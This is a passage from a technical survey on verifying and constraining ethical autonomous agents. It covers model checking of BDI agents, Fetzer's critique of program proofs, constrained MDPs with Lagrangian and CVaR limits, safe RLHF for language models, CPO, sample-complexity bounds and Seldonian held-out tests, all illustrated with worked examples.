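In words, the premise is that whenever the agent believes nothing bad is happening, it is right. Support for this premise has to come from elsewhere, such as sensor tests or a monitor that looks for false assumptions during operation. Dennis and colleagues recommend stating such premises explicitly as separate logical formulas and using them to derive further results after the model checking. They object to the alternative, building a detailed model of the world and checking the whole system inside it, because users and even the modellers may overlook assumptions buried in the model.

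A small difference in the formula can change what the engineer has to assume. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a Gwendolen agent that flies a simulated aircraft. For the rule that the aircraft must stay 500 feet from others, they proved that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. An agent with a failed sensor would also satisfy this formula, because it would never form that belief. The proof therefore supports a claim about distance only if the agent forms the belief every time another aircraft comes within 500 feet.

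Model checking can still find faults in the way a program manages its beliefs. Webster and colleagues required their agent to delete each belief about its fuel level eventually, so that old readings would not pile up. They had already flown the agent in a simulator, but the model checker found a run in which the agent kept an old reading. After the next reading, the agent could have held two different beliefs about its fuel level and approved a route for which it had too little fuel. The researchers corrected the program and checked it again. A faulty gauge is harder to detect because it can give the agent a single, consistent but false belief.

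Research on machine ethics has mostly left open how an agent gets true beliefs about ethically important facts. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed the main working systems, including Ethan. In the case studies, the systems either interpreted evidence with very simple methods or received the facts from a source that the designers assumed to be correct. For example, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed a governor to keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war. They wrote that their research made a major assumption that a machine can tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle, and their test scenarios supplied this information at the start.

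### Annotations

An agent can have true beliefs about its surroundings and still receive a wrong annotation. Suppose the aircraft runs low on fuel and the planner proposes the empty public road. The road is empty, but the approach passes low over a playground, which the planner has overlooked. The annotation lists damage to infrastructure and low flying but not harm to people. The agent chooses the road, and every formula about its choice remains true, because the road was the best site according to the annotations.

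Checking the agent against every possible annotation, as researchers did with the consequence engine, does not help. Such a check establishes that the agent responds correctly to each annotation it might receive, including the incomplete annotation for the road, and the correct response to that annotation is to fly over the playground.

The consequence engine relies on simulation, which suits physical dangers such as falls and collisions. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can identify risks to a person's free will. They think it might reveal a threat to privacy on social media, where software can trace how information spreads, but probably not within a family or a small group of health workers. They also leave open how far an annotation should record the severity of a harm or the uncertainty of a prediction.

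### A robot, two humans and a hole

Outcomes can be bad even when the ethical policy, the beliefs and the annotations are sound, because the agent may have no good action left. Two studies of the consequence engine, one with physical robots and one with a model, illustrate this.

Winfield and other colleagues published the physical trials in 2014. The robot was an e-puck, a small and fairly simple machine, and it had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks played humans who were heading for the hole. The robot could save a "human" by driving towards it, which triggered the "human's" collision avoidance and made it turn away. According to Dennis and colleagues, the robot never fell in, and when there was one "human" it rescued it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, on which "human" moved first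 and on whether the robot had time to reach both.

For their 2015 study, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the task on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in several situations the hole lay between the robot and a human. The researchers then proved a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that human does not fall in.

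This result was better than they had reason to expect. If both humans moved towards the hole at once, a robot with a safe path to each would have to abandon one of them, and the property would fail for that person. In the model, the robot never had a safe path to both, because whenever both were in danger the hole blocked its path to human 2. The property held for human 2 in these cases only because its condition, that the robot had a safe path, was false.

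The researchers exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which computes exact probabilities from a model's transition probabilities. Human 1 falls into the hole with probability 0 and human 2 with probability 0.71875. The engine gives both humans the same priority, and the difference comes from where the robot is when it detects the danger. It can't detect the danger until a human has moved at least once, and by then it has made its first move, to the far corner, which is the closest it can safely get to its goal. From there the hole is between it and human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that a robot that picked at random among equally good squares would have produced a different result.

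It is tempting to set these figures beside those from the physical trials. In the grid at least one human always stays out of the hole, against 58% of the physical runs, and both do so with probability 0.28, against 9%. However, the comparison would be misleading for several reasons:

- The robot on the grid reaches any square in one step, while the e-puck needed time to travel.
- The humans on the grid move by chance, so one may stay safe simply by standing still. The e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole, and small differences in their starting times and directions affected the result.
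- The grid study used the rewritten program, with its stricter order of priorities.
- The figure of 0.71875 is an exact calculation from assumed probabilities and would change if the humans moved less often. The 58% is a frequency from a set of trials, and another set would probably give a slightly different number.

Neither study shows how often a consequence engine would save people near a real hole. The grid study does show that an engine can choose correctly at every step, according to its own priorities, while one of the two people still falls into the hole nearly three times out of four.

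### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that proof cannot guarantee, even in theory, what a computer will do. His article *Program verification* distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm as they can about a triangle, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and only experience can establish how it behaves. Fetzer argued that people who speak of proving a program correct confuse it with an algorithm.

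In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man. They denied that verification researchers aim at an absolute guarantee for programs on physical hardware, and cited work that carefully sets out the limits of verification. Fetzer answered that he had found claims of an absolute guarantee in publications by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless; he objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it guarantees performance.

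The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a proof about a real machine depends on premises about the physical world, and much of their dispute was about what verification researchers had claimed.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that the objection works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. He notes that Newton's theorems also concern a mathematical model, and they are accurate enough to land people on the Moon. His example of combining proof with testing is the operating system kernel seL4. Its developers have verified all its functions, but they still test the code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, the system's speed and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what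 they intended, which resembles testing an ethical policy on scenarios.

Paulson adds that testing has its own weakness. An experienced driver can predict from a short test drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but software doesn't allow this sort of prediction. He compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Tests can miss such a rare combination of conditions, while a model checker that tries every combination will find it if the model includes the relevant conditions.

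Researchers who verify BDI agents make a similar division when they prove properties only of the agent's choices and leave the physical effects to a separate analysis of the control system. This answers much of Fetzer's objection, because the proof no longer includes any claim about how the aircraft will fly. It doesn't answer the whole objection, because a physical computer still has to make the choice, and a memory fault could make it select a plan that it did not select in any run the model checker examined.

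### Testing the rest

Webster and colleagues' work on the 500-feet rule shows what tests can add to a proof. To check this distance rule, they gave the model checker a simple physical model in which another aircraft approaches head-on and the agent turns to avoid it. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest distance was 1,129 feet in this model but 820 feet when they ran the same encounter in a detailed flight simulator.

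The researchers suspected that the turns were the cause, because the aircraft in the simple model changed direction instantly. They measured the rate of turn in the simulator, 0.83 degrees per second, and added it to the model. The closest distance in the model fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held at every sensor range they checked, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre.

Both versions of the model were therefore correct about the 500-feet rule, but both overestimated the distance, which is the dangerous direction for an error. If the rule had required 900 feet, the corrected model would have passed an aircraft that broke the rule in the simulator. The simulator is also a model, so its figure of 820 feet would still need to be checked against real flights.

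A more detailed model can cause verification to miss some of an agent's decisions. If the sensor reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on, the checker can try both values and so cover every input the agent could receive from it. Webster and colleagues warn that a realistic model might contain no head-on approach, in which case the checker would never examine the agent's response to one. They recommend using abstract models to cover all of the agent's decisions and detailed models for rules that involve distances or speeds.

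## Constrained Markov decision processes and limits on average violations

On the grid with the hole, PRISM calculated that human 2 would fall in with probability 0.71875, but the consequence engine's rules did not use such probabilities. In a constrained MDP, the choice of action depends on them.

### The problem and its linear program

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A constrained MDP has at least two, and the policy must maximise the expected total of one while keeping the expected total of each of the others within a threshold. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a driverless car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. If the second quantity is a count of ethical violations, the problem is to

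maximise E(total reward) subject to E(total violations) ≤ b,

where b is the budget that the engineers choose and both averages are over all runs of the policy.

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard account of the theory. The usual solution takes state-action frequencies as its unknowns. The frequency x(s, a) is the expected number of times in a run that the agent is in state s and takes action a. In long runs, a discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for an action and c(s, a) the expected number of violations, the problem becomes

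maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) = d(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s) for every state s,
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b,
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first condition requires the agent to be in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Every line is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. The probability of action a in state s is then x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. The engineer has to know the transition probabilities, as *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states for a version of the problem that limits the average cost per step.

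The hospital robot makes a single decision, so its two frequencies are p, the probability of taking the corridor, and 1 − p, the probability of taking the longer route. With a budget of 0.05 expected wakings, the program maximises 10p + 6(1 − p) subject to 0.2p ≤ 0.05. The reward grows with p, so the solution is p = 0.25, the largest value the budget allows. The robot takes the corridor in a quarter of its runs, scores 7 on average and wakes someone in 5% of runs.

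A rule-based agent that puts not waking patients ahead of avoiding delay always takes the longer route, so it scores 6 and wakes no one. Using the constrained MDP instead would gain the hospital one point per delivery but wake one patient in every twenty deliveries. Neither method can determine whether this trade-off is acceptable. The ranking forbids it, and the budget permits it because someone chose 0.05 instead of 0.

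### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, which picks one fixed action in each state, but an MDP with a budget may not. The robot has only two deterministic policies. Always taking the corridor exceeds the budget, and never taking it leaves the whole budget unused. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, requiring a deterministic policy can reduce performance by as much as the entire difference between the best policy and the worst.

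A policy can be optimal with only a little randomness. *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011) shows that, under mild conditions, a problem with m constraints has an optimal policy that mixes at most m + 1 deterministic ones. With a single budget, two are therefore enough, like the robot's two routes. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) presents a similar result for discounted rewards, in which the number of constraints limits how much a policy randomises during a single run.

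Even a little randomness may be hard to defend. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that if chance decides what a website's customers see or what a car does, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the result. Engineers can make the behaviour reproducible by controlling the random numbers, but this doesn't settle who is accountable or give a satisfying explanation. If a patient asked why the robot woke her, the answer would be that it had drawn a random number below 0.25. Ruling out randomness also makes the problem harder to compute. Deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, and no known algorithm is fast on all large problems of this kind.

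The best policy may also have to depend on how often runs begin in each state, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose the ward is empty on half of all nights and the robot knows when. On empty nights it takes the corridor freely. Those nights use none of the budget, so on the other nights it can take the corridor half the time and still average 0.05 wakings per night (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). Because the ward is sometimes empty, the chance of a waking on an occupied night rises to 10%, twice what it would be if the ward were always occupied.

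This behaviour conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that whatever state an optimal plan reaches, the rest of the plan is optimal from there. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that under limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle, while limits on each individual run do not have this drawback. For example, at the start of the night, the hospital robot's plan has 0.05 expected wakings, but if the robot then finds the ward occupied, the same plan has 0.1, which exceeds the limit it was designed to meet.

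### Putting a price on violations

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit on average violations with a penalty. For each violation, it subtracts a number λ, called a multiplier, from the reward, and it solves the resulting problem as an ordinary MDP.

For the robot, the corridor is then worth 10 − 0.2λ and the longer route 6. If λ is below 20, the robot always takes the corridor, and if it is above 20, the robot never does. At exactly 20 the two routes are worth the same, so every mixture is equally good, including taking the corridor every time. Knowing the right λ is therefore not enough to identify the right policy, a problem that *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns about. The hospital needs the robot to randomise because of the budget. If the hospital instead valued a quiet night at some fixed number of points, it would have no reason to randomise.

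In practice, training algorithms adjust the price as they go. After each round of runs they apply the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − b)),

where Ĉ is the average number of violations just observed and η is a step size. The price rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it is under. Unlike the linear program, this method doesn't need the transition probabilities, because the agent can learn from the rewards and violations in its own runs.

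Suppose η is 10, λ starts at 0, and the robot always takes the better route for the current λ, choosing the longer one if they tie. While the robot uses the corridor, Ĉ is 0.2 and each update raises λ by 1.5. After 14 updates, λ is 21 and the robot switches to the longer route. Each update now lowers λ by 0.5, so after three more updates λ is 19.5 and the robot returns to the corridor for one round, which raises λ back to 21.

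From then on the robot uses the corridor in one round out of four. This is the correct proportion, but an engineer who stopped training and installed the latest policy would get a robot that always takes the corridor or one that never does. A neural network changes more gradually, but the policy and the Lagrange multiplier can still oscillate. The example also assumes that Ĉ is exact, whereas a real algorithm estimates it from a limited number of runs.

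### What an average permits

A budget limits the probability of any violation, and by Markov's inequality it also limits the probability of many. If N is the number of violations in a run, then for any k above 0

P(N ≥ k) ≤ E(N)/k.

With a budget of 0.5, at most half the runs contain a violation, and at most one run in twenty contains ten or more. An agent can reach either extreme:

| | One violation in half the runs | Ten violations in one run of twenty |
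|---|---|---|
| Average per run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs with any violation | 50% | 5% |
| Average in the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| Largest number in a run | 1 | 10 |

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a preprint, tested whether trained agents with similar averages differ in this way. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and develops better tools, and defined three dilemmas in which they expected the unethical action to earn more points:

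- **No Killing:** Passive creatures such as cows are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability:** Wood is valuable, and each unit the agent harvests beyond the eighth in a run is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** Killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away is a violation.

They compared four training methods. One deducts ten points for each violation, and some versions of it also end the run after the first or the fourth. Another multiplies the deduction by a fixed weight, and the researchers tried five weights. The third is the Lagrangian method, with average budgets from 0.5 to 4 violations per run. The fourth gives each complete run a score,

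u = g(v) R − v, where g(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v))).

Here R is the run's total game reward, v is its number of violations and k is the number allowed. The factor g is close to 1 while v is at most k and close to 0 above that. With k = 1, a run that earns 34 points scores 34 without violations, about 33 with one and about −2 with two. Training maximises the average of these scores, so a run with too many violations loses nearly all its points, however few violations the other runs have. A weighted sum of reward and violations does not have this effect, because scoring each run and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the runs and then scoring.

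The researchers trained three agents for each setting from different random seeds. They then ran all the agents in the same environment, for a total of about 2,400 complete runs per setting, and counted every violation.

The four methods produced indistinguishable averages. In No Killing, an agent without ethical training scored about 37 and killed a creature in 95% of its runs. Each method could bring killings close to zero at a score of 31 to 32, and between these extremes all four gave the same trade-off between score and killings. Singh and colleagues expected this result because the average reward and the average number of violations are both weighted sums of the state-action frequencies. An agent trained with a suitable penalty per violation can therefore reach any point on the best trade-off between the two, and no method that scores runs separately can improve on that trade-off.

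The differences appeared when the researchers looked at individual runs. They compared agents with similar average scores in No Killing:

| Method | Average score | Runs with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run score, one killing allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

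In Sustainability, the agent with the per-run score had more than one violation in 10% of runs, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. To check the cause, the researchers gave agents trained on a weighted sum the extra information that the per-run method uses, a running total of reward and violations. These agents did not reproduce the per-run method's result, so the difference probably comes from what the agents were trained to maximise.

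The gap between the per-run and Lagrangian agents in No Killing is small, about 10 runs against 31 in 2,400. The agents also had different limits, with the per-run agents allowed one killing in each run and the Lagrangian agents an average of 0.5. The gap in Sustainability is much larger but less certain. The researchers call Sustainability a weaker test, partly because the penalty for each permitted violation nearly cancelled its reward, and they report that training collapsed for one seed. The per-run agents there averaged 1.14 violations in their worst tenth of runs. An agent that exceeds one violation in a tenth of its runs must average at least two in its worst tenth, so the 10% and 1.14 figures are compatible only if both are averages over the three agents and one agent caused most of the excess.

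The paper's tables give different figures for how often the per-run agent killed anything in No Killing, 48% of runs in one and 56% in the other. The reported rate of 0.0017 killings per step, over runs of roughly 330 steps, fits 56% better. The agent was allowed one killing per run, and on either figure it used that allowance about half the time. Allowing two or four killings made the worst runs worse without raising the average score.

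The Proportional Force dilemma did not test the methods, because even the agent without ethical training almost never struck from a distance. It did reveal a problem with a variant in which a neural network learned the per-run score from examples. The examples for this dilemma included no run with more than one violation, and the network scored three violations as better than one.

Singh and colleagues don't claim certainty about any single run, since both the game and the agents' choices remain random. They accept average limits where a saving in one run makes up for an excess in another, as with electricity or bandwidth. They object to such limits for harms that later good conduct cannot undo.

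### Limits on chance, on the worst runs and on every run

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run, for example P(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05. It does not depend on how many violations a bad run contains, so the agent above with ten violations in one run of twenty satisfies it, while the agent with a single violation in half its runs does not.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the number of violations into account by averaging over the worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for rewards as the mean of those below a chosen percentile. For violations, the worst runs are those with the most. The two extreme agents have CVaRs of 1 and 10 for the worst 5% of runs, so a limit of 2 would accept the frequent small violations and reject the rare large ones, whereas the chance constraint does the opposite.

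When the hospital robot takes the corridor in a quarter of its runs, someone wakes in 5% of all runs. These are its worst 5%, so the CVaR is 1. A CVaR limit of 0.5 would halve its use of the corridor to one run in eight and reduce its score to 6.5. Because CVaR is an average over the worst 5% of runs, an agent with a hundred violations in one run out of 200 has the same CVaR as one with ten violations in one run out of twenty.

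The strictest of these alternatives is a cap that holds with probability 1. Whether an agent may risk another violation then depends on how many it has already committed. An MDP policy depends only on the current state, so the state has to include this information. Singh and colleagues describe Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) as a method that does this by adding the cost budget to the state.

Suppose a run of the hospital robot is a week of seven deliveries and the cap is one waking per week. The best policy takes the corridor every night until someone wakes, then the longer route for the rest of the week. The cap holds in every run, but the probability that a patient wakes falls from 0.2 on the first night to 0.05 on the seventh, because by then someone has usually woken already and the robot is taking the longer route.

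The definition of a run matters just as much. If each delivery is its own run, a cap of one waking has no effect because no delivery wakes more than one patient. The robot can then take the corridor every night. With a cap of zero, the robot must always take the longer route, as the rule-based agent does.

### Average limits in language-model training

Developers of language models have used the same mathematics to limit harmful answers. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the language model is the policy.

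Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The method adjusts a multiplier, which sets the trade-off between reward and cost, while it trains the language model (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the trained model unchanged and makes this trade-off while the model generates its answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and the paper adds one based on a statistical test.

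A limit on average cost permits more when costs can be negative, unlike in the earlier examples. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, count an answer as safe if its cost is at most zero. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". A count of violations cannot go below zero, so a run with no violations can offset violations in other runs only up to its own share of the limit. With negative costs, an exceptionally cautious answer can offset more than that, including a harmful answer to someone else.

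Peng and colleagues found this effect in practice. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it further with the average limit did not make it safer, because the limit was already met and the algorithm had nothing to correct. They also tested two models trained with Safe RLHF whose average costs were well within the limit. The one based on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, but the cost model rated only 90.58% of its answers as safe. The one based on Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92, with only 76.74% of its answers rated as safe.

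Their own method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero however cautious it is. Limiting the average of these values to zero therefore requires essentially every answer to be safe. Peng and colleagues warn that the theory behind the usual multiplier method is likely to fail when the limit leaves no slack, so they use a penalty that never decreases. RePO raised the share of safe answers to 96.08% and 91.46% for the same two base models. GPT-4, judging answers to a largely different set of prompts, rated only 72% and 69% of RePO's answers as safe. It still preferred RePO to Safe RLHF, which had 51% and 46%, but whether a model meets a cost limit depends on who or what measures the cost.

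Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, impose a limit on each training example and give each one its own multiplier, so that training can put more weight on limits that are hard to meet. They compared this with an average limit on three tasks, using small language models. In a search-ranking task, the model with the average limit met it by a wide margin on easy inputs and missed it badly on hard ones. Tightening the average limit did not remove the largest violations. In the safety task, the average violation in the worst 5% of cases was 0.31 with an average limit and 0.09 with individual limits.

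The safety task also measured the loss of helpfulness. The model with individual limits refused every unsafe prompt in the test and lost 5% on a benchmark of helpful answers, while the alternatives lost 9% at the same refusal rate. These results are for test prompts, and Hounie and colleagues do not settle how closely limits on a finite set of training examples hold on new inputs.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep a single constraint but apply it to the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the new and original models' answers, compare the two lists percentile by percentile, and require the reductions to add up to at least a set amount. A version that counts only the highest costs works like a CVaR constraint. Because the total does not subtract increases, the constraint alone does not prevent costs from rising in another part of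 the distribution.

The cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's worst answers had lower costs, but its average cost was higher and its answers were less helpful. Four other versions, which gave more weight to higher costs in different ways, had 94% to 96% safe answers. A version that weighted all percentiles equally (92%) and one that concentrated on a single percentile (88%) did worse than Safe RLHF, and both varied widely between seeds. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied.

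## What finite data can prove about a trained agent

The linear program for the hospital robot assumed that someone wakes on 20% of trips down the corridor. A robot that has to learn this figure must use the corridor, and it wakes patients while it learns. Suppose it wakes someone on 14 of 100 trips. The probability of 14 or fewer is about 8%. The robot then estimates the chance of waking someone at 0.14, so it takes the corridor in 36% of its runs to use up its budget of 0.05. Because the true chance is 0.20, it wakes someone in 7% of its runs instead of 5%.

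Training adds another source of error. When a problem is too large for a linear program, engineers adjust a neural network in many small steps, and the resulting policy may be suboptimal or exceed the budget. A guarantee for a trained agent therefore has to account for violations during learning, estimation error and imperfect optimisation, but most results cover only some of these.

### A limit on each training step

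*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm meant to keep neural-network policies close to their cost limit throughout training. CPO uses runs of the current policy to predict the reward and cost of a slightly different one. The prediction gets worse as the policies diverge, because a different policy visits different states. CPO therefore searches only policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is within a step size δ. KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. Among the policies in this range whose predicted cost is within the limit d, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

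If CPO solves this problem exactly, the expected total cost J of the new policy satisfies

J ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. To find ε, take a state and let the new policy choose one action there, with the old policy choosing all later ones. The expected cost will differ somewhat from that of following the old policy throughout, and ε is the largest such difference, up or down, over all states.

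With a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the cost may exceed the limit by up to 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. Even an ε of 0.01 allows an excess of 14. Smaller steps tighten the bound, partly because ε tends to shrink too, but they slow training. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that in theory never exceeds the limit, but they did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

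The program the researchers ran only approximates the update in the theorem. It solves a simpler problem and estimates its terms from samples, so it can take a bad step and exceed the cost limit. When it cannot find an acceptable step, it makes an update aimed only at reducing the cost. The researchers also add a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

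In simulations of a handful of tasks, CPO did far better than its theorem guarantees. The agents, which included a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the quantity it was limiting, which in most tasks included the safety margin, close to the limit. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but often overshot or undershot it along the way.

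### How many runs learning takes

For problems with finitely many states and actions, theorists can say how much data an algorithm needs to find a good policy with a stated probability. This amount is called the sample complexity. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, so mistakes during learning harm no one. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, assume that the agent learns from complete runs of H steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the amounts are:

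| Source of data | Final policy may exceed the budget by ε | Final policy must meet the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator (samples) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Complete runs (runs) | SAH³ / ε² | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is an accuracy the engineer chooses. The final policy's expected reward must also come within ε of the best possible. The quantity ζ is the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy.

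The last column is larger because an algorithm that must not exceed the budget has to plan for a smaller one, in case its estimates are wrong. If the hospital robot aims for 0.04 wakings per run instead of 0.05, it takes the corridor in 20% of its runs and scores 6.8 instead of 7. In general, if the reward is at most 1 per step, reducing the budget by Δ lowers the reward by at most HΔ/ζ, because the agent can meet the smaller budget by following the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of its runs. To keep this loss below ε, Δ can be at most εζ/H, and the estimates must be about that accurate. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the agent needs (H/ζ)² times as many runs. For the hospital robot, H is 1 and ζ is 0.05, so the factor is 400.

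Vaswani and colleagues also proved that when the policy must meet the budget, no algorithm with a simulator can do substantially better in the worst case. According to *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), when a policy may slightly exceed its budgets, the number of samples sufficient to learn it grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

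These formulas give enormous numbers of runs for realistic agents. An agent that observes 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states. With four actions, runs of 100 steps and an accuracy of 1 point out of a possible 100, SAH³/ε² is more than four trillion runs. In practice, engineers use neural networks that generalise from one state to similar ones, but Liu, Li and Yang's theorem does not cover such methods.

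### Violations while the agent learns

The last column of the table covers only the final policy. An agent learning in a real hospital may exceed its budget many times before it reaches that policy.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, limit violations during learning itself. Their first algorithm needs a policy that engineers already know is strictly within the budget, and it follows this policy until it has enough data to consider others. It then estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, it runs the one with the highest estimated reward. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the budget.

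For the hospital robot, the known safe policy is the longer route. A cautious robot could begin by assuming that the corridor always wakes someone and take it in at most 5% of runs. Once its data put the probability of waking someone at no more than 0.25, it could take the corridor in 20% of runs. It would approach the best policy from below the budget, but slowly, because it would rarely visit the corridor. Similarly, the theorem's bound on reward lost during learning grows as the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost narrows.

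If the engineers know only that a safe policy exists, a second algorithm keeps the total excess below a constant, however long the learning continues. Of the six earlier methods the researchers list, five have a bound on the excess that grows with the square root of the number of runs. The sixth has no excess but requires known transition probabilities. Policies under the budget offset policies over it in the total, so the agent can still exceed the budget for some periods while the total stays below the constant. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines violations to an initial estimation phase. With high probability, this phase has a bounded length and every later policy meets the limit.

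"Zero violation" in these papers means the expected cost never exceeds the budget. A hospital robot with a budget of 0.05 could still wake someone in one run out of twenty throughout its training.

### A test on held-out data

Engineers can also train an agent by any method and test the result before anyone relies on it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework around such tests. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable, and an error probability α. Given data D, the algorithm a must satisfy

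P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

The only random element is the data, so this is a confidence guarantee. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that is likely to perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

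The split matters because a search through many policies favours those that pass by luck. If 20 unacceptable policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 64%. An algorithm that chooses its candidate without looking at the second part of the data tests only one policy on it.

"No solution found" counts as safe, since the user can keep the existing policy. An algorithm that always gave this answer would meet the guarantee but be useless, so researchers also report how often their algorithm finds a solution.

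One way to compute the upper bound is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent runs with costs between 0 and R, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − α, no higher than

observed average + R √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

Suppose engineers hold out 1,000 runs of a candidate policy, with costs between 0 and 10 and an average of 0.1. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so the margin is 10 × √(3.0/2,000), or about 0.39. The upper bound is about 0.49, so the candidate passes a budget of 0.5. With 900 runs and the same average, the bound would have been about 0.51 and the candidate would have failed.

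Most of the 0.49 is margin. If the budget were 0.11 instead of 0.5, the engineers would need about 1.5 million runs to pass a policy with the same observed average.

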